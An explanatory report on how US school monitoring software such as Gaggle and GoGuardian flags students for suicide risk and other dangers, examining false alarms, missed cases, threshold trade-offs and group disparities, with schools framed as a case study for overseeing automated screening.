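# Automated flagging of vulnerable users: what school monitoring shows about overseeing AI and its users

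## How school monitoring software works

School monitoring software scans what students write, search for or store on school accounts and devices, and notifies an adult when something suggests a child may be in danger. It looks mostly for signs of suicide and self-harm, threats of violence, bullying, abuse, drug use and sexual images. In the United States, school districts (the local bodies that run public schools) usually buy it from private companies for a yearly fee. It covers emails, essays, chats, web searches and, increasingly, conversations with AI chatbots, including at night and at weekends. Each item that the automated scan picks out as possibly worrying is a flag. A flag sent to someone expected to act, such as a principal or counsellor, is an alert.

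A web filter blocks pages, whereas monitoring software traces worrying content to a particular student and shares it with staff, according to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025). A US federal law, the Children's Internet Protection Act, requires schools that take certain federal funds to use a filter and to monitor what minors do online. Vendors often cite the Act when parents ask why their child is being monitored. In *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal commentary, Cai (2026) argues that Congress meant to restrict access to harmful material, not to justify constant surveillance of behaviour. Schools can give student records to vendors without asking parents because US privacy law treats a contractor doing work for a school as a school official.

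Nobody publishes a current count of the American schools that use this software. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, nine in ten secondary-school teachers reported that their schools did, according to O'Daffer and colleagues. Most of the evidence on how the software performs is also American. In England, the Department for Education's statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, requires schools to have appropriate filtering and monitoring systems and to review regularly whether they work. Ways to monitor include using software and having staff watch screens in person.

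### Vendors, reach and price

The monitoring companies mentioned most often are Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly, Lightspeed Systems, Bark and ManagedMethods. Their sizes are hard to compare because most also sell filters or classroom tools and tend to report one total for all their products.

Gaggle has the clearest figures, with roughly 1,500 districts and 6 million students according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Securly's *Comprehensive wellness visibility for K-12 students* gives 8.6 million students for Aware, its monitoring tool, while a company press release gives more than 20 million across all its products. Lightspeed Systems also reports more than 20 million students, in 42 countries, across all its products. Komando (2026), in *The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside*, repeats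 a figure of about 27 million for GoGuardian, which probably covers more than Beacon, the company's tool for detecting self-harm and violence. For Beacon alone, GoGuardian (2025) said only "millions". Bark reports a number of districts, 3,700. The reach of ManagedMethods, which added AI safety monitoring to a security product for Google and Microsoft accounts (ManagedMethods, 2021), is harder to estimate. These numbers should not be added together, because a district can buy from several companies at once.

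The software is cheap per child. Gaggle told US senators in 2021 that it typically charged less than $6 per student a year, and contracts support this. Gaggle offered one Californian district a price of $4.85 for each of 12,100 students, discounted from a list price of $7.00. Vancouver, in Washington state, agreed to pay $328,036 for three school years, which Bryan and Lurye compare to the cost of one extra counsellor. Lawrence, in Kansas, renewed for a year at $53,000, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved*. Bark's basic version is free. Bark's *Online safety is integral to any school’s safety plan* lists paid versions at $3 and $3.75 per student a year, with minimum charges of $1,200 and $1,500. These prices exclude the time school staff spend dealing with alerts.

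### From a message to a response

The fullest public description of the process is a letter Gaggle sent in October 2021 to Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Markey, who had asked how the company monitors students (Gaggle, 2021). Suppose a student types "I can't do this any more" into a Google document on her school account late one night.

Gaggle's system collects the document through an interface that the district has authorised. In some cases school email passes through Gaggle's own mail servers. Gaggle monitors the account rather than the machine, so it makes no difference whether she is using a school laptop or her own. This can confuse families. Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Safety Management System*, a page for parents, says that Gaggle does not monitor a home computer, but that it monitors everything a student does while logged into a district account, wherever they log in.

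A mixture of keywords, algorithms and machine learning then decides whether to flag the sentence. Most writing isn't flagged, and after 30 days Gaggle deletes material that shows no threat of harm. If the sentence is flagged, a member of the Gaggle Safety Team, the company's review staff, reads the surrounding text. Critics cited by Cai say reviewers go through hundreds of incidents an hour. The reviewer dismisses the flag if the document turns out to be, for example, a scene for drama class or a complaint about algebra. If it looks like distress, a second reviewer examines the full context, assigns a category and judges how severe and urgent the matter is. The student's name, grade and school are hidden from everyone except the top tier of the team, who see them when they need to notify the school.

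If the second reviewer finds the item worrying but not urgent, Gaggle emails the school's emergency contacts. If it suggests an immediate threat to the student or someone else, Gaggle telephones them. The district chooses these contacts, who may be a superintendent, a principal or a counsellor. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child at home. Gaggle handles sexual images of children separately. It reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law requires, and tells the school that they exist without sending them.

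Gaggle counted 340,306 emailed alerts and 20,085 emergency phone calls from this process in the 2020–21 school year, so about one alert in eighteen was urgent enough for a call. Roughly 40% of the total concerned suicide and self-harm, and about a quarter concerned violence towards others.

Gaggle reports in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* that an adult needs to know about 0.0036% of "cases", or thereabouts. "Cases" must mean all scanned items rather than flagged ones, because the same page gives a yearly volume of about 10 billion items, and 360,391 alerts is 0.0036% of that. The percentage therefore measures how rare alerts are, not how often they are right. Gaggle also describes police checks as extremely rare, at about 0.41% of incidents. If that share held in 2020–21, police made nearly 1,500 visits that year.

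All of this is the company's own account. Bryan and Lurye describe the same order of events, from the algorithm to human reviewers to the school and occasionally the police, and Gaggle's current website describes the steps in nearly the same words the company used in 2021. The range of material it monitors has grown. In 2021 the company told the senators that it did not monitor web browsing. By 2023 it was offering to review searches that another company's web filter had flagged (Gaggle, 2023). Its site now lists web activity in three major browsers, as well as activity outside the browser on some computers, although the company still denies elsewhere on the same page that it monitors browsers at all.

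AI chatbots are the newest addition to what the software monitors. Gaggle says, for example, that it could issue an alert about suicidal thoughts that a student typed into a chatbot but never sent. Its competitor GoGuardian (2026) announced that Beacon would show schools both the student's prompts and the chatbot's replies, and that its coverage of Google Docs now extended to personal smartphones.

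Districts can also change the order of the final steps described in the letter. Austin ISD's *Gaggle Student Safety Device Monitoring* explains that in Austin, Texas, the most urgent alerts go straight to the district's own police dispatch at any time, so police respond first rather than as a last resort. Less urgent alerts go to school staff, who review weekend alerts on the next school day and do not review alerts from holidays.

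### Three levels of severity

Gaggle sorts what its reviewers find into three levels: "violation", "questionable content" and "possible student situation". An undated Gaggle rubric gives examples of each. Swearing is a violation, and the student gets a warning by email. Writing about past struggles with suicide, or about suicidal thoughts without sign of an imminent threat, is questionable content, and the school gets an email. An imminent plan of suicide is a possible student situation, and somebody at the school gets a phone call. When several reasons apply, Gaggle uses the strongest response, and reviewers who are unsure are supposed to err on the side of caution.

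The middle level therefore includes serious cases. A student who writes that she has been thinking about killing herself, with no plan and no date, belongs in it, alongside many cases that are much less serious. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*, Gaggle made 408 detections in its first weeks in Lawrence in late 2023. Of these, 188 became alerts, and only nine of the alerts were possible student situations. The district said the system records violations without alerting anyone, which differs slightly from the rubric.

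The criteria for each alert level also vary between versions. Wake County Public School System's overview, *Gaggle* (2021), counted any use, possession or sale of alcohol, tobacco or drugs as a possible student situation. The undated rubric reserves the top level for possession of an illegal substance or intent to buy or sell one. A sentence about drinking at a party could prompt a phone call under one version and an email under the other.

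Other vendors use their own scales. Lightspeed rates risks as low, medium, high or imminent. Under a draft procedure from an Illinois district, BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, low and medium alerts appear on a dashboard and require no action. A principal reviews high alerts by the end of the school day, or on the next school day if they arrive out of hours, and imminent alerts require an immediate response. GoGuardian says that Beacon's AI assesses severity, while the district sets the sensitivity for each category of risk and decides who receives which alerts. Alert counts from different vendors are therefore hard to compare.

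### Keywords and classifiers

The oldest way to find worrying messages is to keep a list of words and flag every text that contains one. Keyword matching is fast, and anyone can see why a message was flagged, but it ignores context. Gaggle gives the example of "Hit me with the next question" and "My mother hit me again". The software flags both or neither, depending on whether "hit" is on the list.

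A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label many texts as worrying or harmless, and a program adjusts itself until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. It then scores each new text by how closely it resembles the worrying ones. It can learn to treat "my mother hit me" differently from "hit me with". It can also pick up the labellers' mistakes and habits, which matters for Gaggle because its own reviewers do the labelling. Most products seem to combine the two methods. Gaggle still uses keywords, and adds filters for local slang when a district reports some.

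Lawrence ran both kinds of system at once. Over the same few weeks, Gaggle made 408 detections and the district's older keyword filter made 546,572, more than 1,300 times as many. A spokesperson told the Lawrence Journal-World that a large majority of the filter's detections were false. The classifier cannot be credited with the whole difference, because Gaggle's human reviewers also throw items out and the two systems may not have scanned the same material. The district also did not report how many students in real trouble each system missed, which matters because a system can always cut its false alarms by flagging less.

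### What fourteen companies tell their customers

O'Daffer and colleagues tried to find out how typical this is. They searched a database of American public spending and an index of educational technology, found 169 companies that might qualify, and narrowed the list to the 14 that sold schools monitoring tied to individual students. Two people then separately coded each company's website, using material saved between February and June 2024, and resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

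Twelve of the 14 companies monitored students around the clock, wherever they were. Ten reported using AI to flag activity, and the other four used automated methods that they did not explain. Five monitored at least some activity on students' own computers or phones. Four gave individual students a running "wellness" or "risk" score, which is different from judging one message at a time. Only Bark published prices.

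Only six companies reported having a human team that reviewed the automated flags, and two offered some form of crisis response by their own staff. In the detailed results, that response was mostly calling the police. Gaggle and Netsweeper both did so "as needed" after hours, and only Gaggle offered virtual crisis support.

The study's count of six companies with human reviewers is probably too low. It lists Gaggle as having none, although Gaggle had described two rounds of human review to the senators three years earlier. It also lists Securly as having none, but Securly now sells round-the-clock review by human analysts as a service called On-Call. The researchers used company websites because school administrators see them when buying, but acknowledge that websites are marketing and may not match practice.

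Even companies that have reviewers may not use them for every alert. Bark mentions human review only for severe emergency alerts. Lightspeed Systems advertises a team that evaluates all alerts day and night, but according to one of its help pages, out-of-hours review depends on the district's settings. A district has to ask about its own contract to find out whether a reviewer will read an alert before the principal does.

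### Measuring the errors

The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is typical. Of 10,000 student messages, ten come from students in real danger. The base rate, which is the share of scanned messages that come from students in danger, is therefore 0.1%. The software gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
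| Messages flagged | 108 | 25 |
| Real dangers flagged | 8 | 5 |
| Real dangers missed (false negatives) | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless messages flagged (false positives) | 100 | 20 |
| Recall: share of real dangers flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Precision: share of flags that are correct | 7% | 20% |
| False-positive rate: share of harmless messages flagged | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With the lower threshold, the software wrongly flags only one harmless message in a hundred, but 93% of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one. Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct, but the software then misses three more students.

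A vendor's accuracy figure means little unless the vendor explains how it was calculated. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises "Less Than 1% False Positives" without a definition. If this means that fewer than 1% of its alerts are wrong, it is a remarkable result. If it means that fewer than 1% of harmless items are flagged, it is uninformative, because a company that sends alerts about 0.0036% of what it scans would have a false-positive rate far below 1% even if every alert were mistaken.

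Schools' own records don't settle how accurate the software is. Schools can count non-issues, the alerts that staff judged to need no action. A non-issue is close to a false positive but not the same, since staff may misjudge an alert or take no action because a student in real distress already sees a therapist. Recall, the share of students in danger whom the software flags, is harder to measure because someone would have to find the students it missed, who don't appear in the vendor's data.

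### Why schools are a useful test case

Researchers in AI safety use the term scalable oversight for ways of supervising more activity than people could check themselves, usually with automated help. The AI systems they have in mind produce too much work, or work that is too difficult, for a human to inspect piece by piece. School monitoring shares the problem of volume. Gaggle alone reports scanning 9 billion items in the 2025–26 school year, far more than any staff could read. Software therefore scans everything, a small number of reviewers read what it flags, and a counsellor or principal with other work to do reads what the reviewers pass on. A mistake can mean missing a suicide plan or sending police to the home of a child who was writing fiction. When Gaggle wrote to the senators in 2021, it said its monitoring service was 12 years old, and school monitoring has by now produced public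 records, complaints, contracts and a few studies. Proposals for overseeing AI often assume that the automated screen will be good enough, that reviewers will keep up, and that somebody will act sensibly on what they find. The evidence from schools can help test these assumptions.

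## Setting the threshold: false alarms and missed cases

Very few students are in acute danger at any one time, so even accurate software with a carefully chosen threshold tends to raise more false alarms than correct ones.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*.

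precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all scanned items that are both dangerous and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a district has 10,000 students, of whom 100 (1%) are at acute risk, and its monitoring software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The software flags 90 of the 100 students at risk and 495 of the other 9,900. Of the 585 students flagged, 90 are at risk, so precision is about 15%. An administrator who hears that the software catches 90% of students at risk and wrongly flags only 5% of the others would probably not guess that more than five in six of its flags are wrong.

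Most products score messages rather than students, and dangerous messages are much rarer than students in danger. Suppose a million messages include 100 real cases. Recall is still 90%, but the false-positive rate is now 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the rate in the first example. The software flags 90 real cases and about 1,000 harmless messages, so its precision is about 8%, roughly half that of the first example.

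A shortcut for this calculation is to divide recall by the false-positive rate. The result, called the positive likelihood ratio, is the number by which a flag multiplies the odds of danger. In the district of 10,000, the ratio is 18, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. For the million messages, the ratio is 900, but that turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into only 900 to 9,999.

Real prediction tools fall well short of both. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, with precision from 6% to 17%. The algorithms mostly used health records rather than students' writing, and the reviewers judged only three of the studies to be at low risk of bias. Precision still depends on the base rate in schools, though. With a likelihood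 ratio of 10, precision is 0.1% for predicting suicide in the general population over a year, and 66% for predicting further self-harm among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves.

This makes it easy to report misleadingly good results. Some of the pooled studies compared people who had harmed themselves with a similar number who had not. The base rate in their data was therefore close to 50%, and a precision figure from such a test is almost useless to a school.

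### What a higher threshold gains and loses

The table adds two more threshold settings for the same district of 10,000 students, 100 of whom are at acute risk. The numbers are invented, but real classifiers show the same general pattern.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Students in danger flagged | 97 | 90 | 60 |
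| Students in danger missed | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Students wrongly flagged | 1,980 | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 5% | 15% | 38% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one wrongly flags 396 fewer students but misses 30 more who are in danger, or about 13 false alarms avoided for each extra student missed. A school that thinks missing a student is worse than 13 false alarms should prefer the middle threshold to the high one. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds seven more students in danger but wrongly flags another 1,485, or 212 false alarms for each extra student found.

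Precision is better at the high threshold and recall is better at the low one, so choosing between them means deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. That depends on what an alert leads to, since a false alarm does much less harm when it prompts a friendly word from a counsellor than when it prompts a visit from the police.

Spittal and colleagues describe a study of people attending specialist mental health appointments, in which the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Although risk was strongly concentrated in this group, most of the attempts and deaths were among patients whom a threshold set that high would have classed as low risk.

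*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (September 2026) ran a small test comparing a language model trained on Arabic calls with one trained on English translations of the same calls. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among 42 others. The Arabic model found 12 and raised 3. Finding four more high-risk calls is worth three more false alarms, but 30% of these calls were high-risk. If 1% had been, the English model's precision would have fallen from 73% to about 6%. With only 18 high-risk calls, the difference between the models could also be due to chance.

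### What districts have counted

Lawrence, Kansas, has released more figures than most districts, covering several stages of the process. For about four weeks from 20 November 2023, the district ran its old keyword filter alongside Gaggle, and the Lawrence Journal-World obtained the totals. In July 2024 the superintendent gave a different set of numbers, which The Lawrence Times published. A year later the Associated Press analysed data from a public records request (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*).

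| Period | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| About four weeks, late 2023 | Hits from the old keyword filter | 546,572 |
| Same weeks | Gaggle detections | 408 |
| Same weeks | Gaggle alerts to the district | 188 |
| Same weeks | Urgent alerts | 9 |
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Items Gaggle "flagged" | 260,000 |
| Same months | Items the district acted on | 1,000 |
| Same months | "Possible student situations" | 28 |
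| Ten months (Associated Press) | Gaggle alerts to the district | more than 1,200 |
| Same ten months | Alerts that officials judged non-issues | almost two-thirds |

Before the launch, school board member Ronald Gordon-Ross told the Lawrence Journal-World that Gaggle seemed to give "fewer false hits" than the old filter, and the counts support this. But many staff had expected alerts only rarely, and 188 in four weeks overwhelmed some schools. Gordon-Ross said afterwards that some of the non-urgent alerts concerned students who were writing about their struggles in college essays.

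Over the longer period, homework caused more than 200 false alarms, about a quarter of all non-issues. Lurye describes a student whom Gaggle flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also flagged photography students for nudity that wasn't there, and the district later adjusted the settings to reduce such alerts. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, describes another false alarm, in which a student wrote that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs.

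The school district in Grand Rapids, Michigan, also reported thousands of false alerts from Gaggle, according to WHYY's *School districts across Pa. are monitoring students online*. Several Texas universities and school districts received so many irrelevant alerts from the monitoring product Social Sentinel that many stopped using it.

The records from GoGuardian look much worse than those from Lawrence. *GoGuardian* (Maass, Barnett and Kelley, 2023), a report for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, analysed records from ten school districts. In Imperial, California, a district of about 4,400 students, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 website visits in six days. More than a thousand were searches for video games that the school's filter would let through, and 44 were visits to the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Just over a hundred searches were overtly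 about drugs, and the only direct reference to suicide was a song title.

Most of these errors came from matching words without context. In Lake Travis, Texas, the word "colon" set off more than 900 flags, some for pages about punctuation and others for pages about Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish surname is Colón. GoGuardian also matched words in page code that students never saw. This feature was meant to find explicit or inappropriate web pages, so its record is weak evidence of how well software detects distress.

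GoGuardian's more selective feature, Smart Alerts, raises an alert when its algorithm is at least 50% confident that a page is explicit. If that confidence were accurate, at least half of the alerts would be right. But in the one district whose records Maass and colleagues could examine in detail, only two of dozens of alerts seemed to concern explicit material. One of the others was for a full-screen calculator. A district that sets a 50% threshold on a score like this can't know how many false alarms and missed cases to expect until someone compares the scores with what the pages contained.

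Beacon, GoGuardian's product for detecting suicide and self-harm risk, did better. In Union County, Florida, most of the roughly two dozen alerts followed searches that were obviously about suicide. One of the false alarms came from a student who used a crossword solver to find another word for "Western necktie" and got answers that included "noose". Maass and colleagues suggest that Beacon does better because people searching about suicide tend to use specific words. Only one other district supplied Beacon records, and its only alert was false.

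Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, between October 2023 and October 2024, according to Bryan and Lurye. That was about 10% of the district's enrolment. At its arts school, the share was about one in four. Many of the alerts were serious, but others concerned things like an essay on the importance of consent or a silly chat between friends.

A very small error rate per item can lead to false flags for a large share of students. Gaggle's totals of about 10 billion items a year and 6 million students come to nearly 1,700 items per student. If a student produces *N* harmless items and the software wrongly flags each with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 2,000 items a year and a false-positive rate of one in 20,000, nearly one student in ten would get a false flag. The formula assumes that errors fall at random,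 but they probably cluster on students who write a lot of fiction and personal essays, which might help explain the arts school.

### The vendor's own survey

The lowest published error rate comes from a survey that Gaggle paid for and the EdWeek Research Center conducted in May and June 2022. Gaggle's *Guardian Angel Or Big Brother?* reports that the 209 Gaggle customers surveyed gave a median estimate of 15% for the share of their alerts that were false positives, compared with 20% for users of other products. If Gaggle's customers are even roughly right, the company's advertised "Less Than 1% False Positives" cannot mean that fewer than 1% of its alerts are wrong.

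The same customers' median estimate for false negatives was zero. The survey asked what percentage of alerts were false negatives, which makes little sense, because a case the software misses produces no alert. The respondents also had no way of knowing what it had missed. Even so, 7% of Gaggle users and 15% of other users said they had faced threats to school safety in the past two years that their software had not helped to identify.

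Another answer suggests that these estimates are unreliable. Respondents said their software had helped to prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. Gaggle calculates that this would be 19 suicides in an average district of 3,700 students. Spittal and colleagues use a suicide rate of 0.01% a year for the general population. At that rate, a district of that size would have fewer than one suicide in two years, so respondents can't have been counting deaths that would otherwise have happened. Perhaps they counted every suicidal student whom the school had helped.

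### Why the figures disagree

How good Gaggle's record in Lawrence looks depends on which figures are compared. In the Associated Press data, somewhat more than a third of alerts were not dismissed by officials. About 5% of alerts in the first four weeks were urgent. The 28 possible student situations were about 0.01% of the 260,000 items that the superintendent mentioned. Those items can't have been counted the same way as the earlier 408 detections, because at the earlier pace Gaggle would have made fewer than 4,000 detections by July. The 260,000 may be the items that the algorithm picked out before Gaggle's reviewers discarded most of them.

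The Vancouver figure is the share of students with at least one alert, right or wrong, so it is not an error rate, and a student with five alerts counts once. The Imperial figure counts website visits before anyone has reviewed them. GoGuardian told senators that its main product, Admin, generated 44 million alerts in 2020, or about 4.6 per student. Gaggle's figures come to roughly one alert for every 17 students a year. The gap between the two companies probably has more to do with where in the process each one counts alerts than with how the students behave.

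People also disagree about what counts as an error. Under Gaggle's rules, a college essay about past suicidal thoughts is questionable content, so its reviewers are right to pass it on, but a principal who reads it and finds that the student is fine records a non-issue. In December 2023, an alert about threatening language in a student's email led to a brief lockdown at a Lawrence high school. Officials determined that nobody had made a threat. The district announced that the system had "worked as intended", according to the Journal-World, though a parent might well have called the alert a false alarm.

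The Associated Press figure is the best of these for estimating precision, because school officials judged the individual alerts and neither the vendor nor a campaign group chose the examples. But it covers one district, and officials can be wrong about a student who says everything is fine. The survey, done for a company whose product the respondents had chosen, asked them to recall a percentage. Its median of 15% is still compatible with a rate of almost two-thirds in Lawrence, since half the respondents gave figures at or above the median.

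### Tests on young people's own writing

Vendors don't publish accuracy tests that outsiders can check, so the best evidence comes from medical research. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, used an app that recorded what teenagers typed on their own phones, with consent from the participants and from the parents of those who were minors. Trained staff labelled all 171,468 text entries from 22 teenagers aged 13 to 18, with two people reading each entry. They found 749 entries about suicide, a base rate of 0.44%, and because they had read every entry, they could count those the software missed.

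The researchers compared a list of words and phrases adapted to teenage slang with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, given instructions and eight examples. Both had a recall of 86%, so each missed about 105 of the 749 entries it should have flagged. The word list's precision was 57%, which implies roughly 490 false alarms, and GPT-4o mini's was 36%, which implies roughly 1,150. GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate was still only about 0.7%, so a company could truthfully advertise "less than 1% false positives" even though nearly two out of three of the system's flags were wrong.

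These were teenagers at high risk. The researchers also tested the word list on 30 younger and less severely affected participants, whose 54,221 entries included only 34 about suicide. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.68 to 0.40, and Bloom and colleagues think this was probably because of the lower base rate. The base rate could be even lower in an ordinary school.

An entry can also be about suicide without the student being in danger. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one larger group, and 53% were about suicide in some way. Of these, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only about 14.5% expressed the writer's own current and apparently sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If only that 14.5% count as correct flags, the word list's precision is about 8%, compared with 53% if every entry about suicide counts.

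GPT-4o mini was not much help in picking out the sincere, current, first-person entries from those the word list had flagged. It found 65% of them, and only 34% of the entries it picked were correct. It struggled to tell a complaint about missing a bus from a real statement of intent when both used "kms", short for "kill myself". Using the word list and then the model still improved on the word list alone. With the word list alone, the odds that an entry would be flagged were 1.33 times as high for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as for other patients, and with both tools they were 2.7 times as high.

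Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4o mini, and the researchers did no further training on teenagers' messages, so these results don't show how well the best current system would do. Some of the difficulty would remain, because the app recorded only what the teenagers typed, not the replies, and even the coders found it hard to judge whether some serious statements reflected real intent without knowing more about the person.

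Other recent tests are further from the conditions in schools. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT models agreed closely with human ratings of posts on r/SuicideWatch, a forum for discussing suicide. The models were more likely to misclassify short posts and posts with little context, which is worrying because much of what students type is short. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning system in a challenge to identify at-risk adolescents from their speech had an accuracy of 74%. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor measure for rare dangers, because a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate in the district where 1% of students are at risk.

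*Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a review, concludes that existing research doesn't yet show that models are ready to make real-time decisions in services for adolescents. Many studies analyse past data and group together suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour. A school choosing a threshold needs to distinguish them because they call for different responses.

### Estimating what the software misses

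Schools rarely find out which students the software missed. Even if a school later learns that a student was in danger, it may have no reason to check her documents for earlier warning signs.

Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that student journalists in Lawrence sent test messages about self-harm that Gaggle failed to detect. Administrators told the students to stop testing, The Lawrence Times reported. Tests like these take little effort and are worth doing, but they show only whether the software catches the messages that testers think of writing.

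A better method is to have trained readers label a random sample of the items the software didn't flag, without knowing how the software scored them. Multiplying the share of real cases in the sample by the total number of unflagged items gives an estimate of the missed cases. Recall is then the number of real cases the software flagged, divided by the sum of that number and the estimated misses.

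The difficulty is again that real cases are rare. In the example of a million messages, the software flags about 1,090 and leaves nearly 999,000 unflagged, ten of which are real cases. If readers check 10,000 unflagged messages at random, there is about a 90% chance that they find no cases. When a sample of *n* items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here, that means the unflagged messages could include up to about 300 missed cases. Since the software found 90, its recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

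Readers can do much better by concentrating on messages where misses are likely. They might check half of the 10,000 messages that scored just below the threshold and one in a hundred of the rest. Each miss they find in the first group then counts as two, and each miss in the second counts as a hundred. They can't skip the low-scoring messages, because a classifier will give a low score to a message containing slang it doesn't recognize.

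Lawrence had an unusually good opportunity to look for missed cases while it was running both systems. Staff could have read a few thousand of the old filter's hits that Gaggle had not flagged, which would have taken fairly little effort and could have revealed misses, at least those containing an obvious keyword. There is no sign that anyone did. According to Budington, in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, a member of the public requested any audits of the software's effectiveness or bias, and the district replied that it had none. The closest thing it could offer was a tally of alerts. The district forwarded the request to Gaggle, which said it could not answer fully without disclosing intellectual property and cited the survey it had commissioned.

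Schools could also start with students they know were in danger, such as those who went to hospital or told a counsellor, and check whether the software had flagged them beforehand. This would measure missed students instead of missed messages. Some students in a crisis type nothing about it, so no threshold will catch them.

Both methods intrude on privacy, especially sampling, in which adults read the private writing of children the software did not flag. Bloom and colleagues had consent and used software to remove names and other identifying details. A school would need similar protections, but if it used neither method, it would keep scanning everything students write without knowing how many children in danger the scan misses.

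### Whether the extra alerts are worth it

Vendors and districts argue that schools must accept false alarms to miss fewer children. An industry executive told Education Week (2019) that it was unfair to focus on false positives. In 2024 Anne Costello, a board member in Lawrence, spoke of "the trade for the greater good". Officials there say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

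Some false alarms also do good. A counsellor at a Vancouver high school told Bryan and Lurye that alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know and build relationships with them. A student at the arts school, whom the principal had called in over a mildly violent short story, was glad that the school was being careful but thought it "a bit much".

The argument is reasonable up to a point. At a precision of 15%, a counsellor talks to six or seven students for each one in danger, and many people would accept that if the conversations were short and kind. The argument is less convincing when staff have too many alerts to read properly. It also assumes that the extra alerts catch more children. Education Week (2021) reported that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thought it was unclear whether these systems could find a high percentage of students at risk while avoiding false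 flags.

Many false alarms come from a poor classifier rather than a cautious threshold. Lowering the threshold raises more false alarms but misses fewer children, while a poor classifier can raise more false alarms without missing any fewer. Flagging pages about punctuation, as GoGuardian did, made nobody safer, and neither did making Lawrence students explain a copy of *Romeo and Juliet*. In the test by Bloom and colleagues, GPT-4o mini raised more than twice as many false alarms as the word list and found the same share of the entries about suicide. A district that wants to know whether its false alarms help it find more children at risk could compare products in the same way, by running them on the same labelled sample and counting the false alarms at equal recall.

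## Checking whether some groups are flagged more

A district-wide error rate can hide large differences between groups of students. Critics often call monitoring software biased, by which they may mean that it flags one group more often, that it wrongly flags one group more often, or that a flag does more damage to one group than to another. Each claim needs different evidence, and software can be biased in one of these ways but not another.

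### Three measures of disparity

The simplest measure is the flag rate, the share of a group's students whom the software flags at least once in a given period. A district can calculate it without judging whether any flag was right. But a higher rate doesn't by itself prove that the software treats a group unfairly, because a group in more danger should be flagged more often.

To find out whether the software *wrongly* flags some groups more often, a district needs each group's false-positive rate, counted in students rather than messages. It should also calculate recall for each group, since the software can also fail a group by missing students who need help.

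A group's harm rate is the share of flags on its members that lead to a particular harm, such as a suspension, a police visit or being outed as LGBTQ. It counts correct flags as well as wrong ones, because a suicidal student can still be harmed if the school's phone call tells her parents that she is gay.

The first two measures can give different results, as an invented district of 10,000 students shows. In this district, 2,000 students are LGBTQ, and 4% of them are at acute risk, compared with 1% of the others. The fourfold difference follows an estimate that Gaggle cited to the senators from the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ young people. The software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both groups.

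| | LGBTQ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| At acute risk | 80 | 80 |
| At risk and flagged | 72 | 72 |
| Wrongly flagged | 96 | 396 |
| Flag rate | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Precision | 43% | 15% |

The software has the same error rates for LGBTQ students as for other students, but it flags LGBTQ students 1.4 times as often. All of the difference comes from correct flags. LGBTQ students are slightly less likely to be wrongly flagged, because a slightly larger share of them are in danger and any flag on those students is correct.

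Now suppose the software reacts to words about sexuality, so that its false-positive rate for LGBTQ students is 10% instead of 5%. It wrongly flags 192 of them, and their flag rate rises to 13.2%, more than twice that of other students. But precision is still higher for LGBTQ students, at 27% compared with 15% for everyone else. A vendor that compared only precision could truthfully report that its flags were more accurate for LGBTQ students, even though the software was twice as likely to flag an LGBTQ student in no danger as a non-LGBTQ student in no danger.

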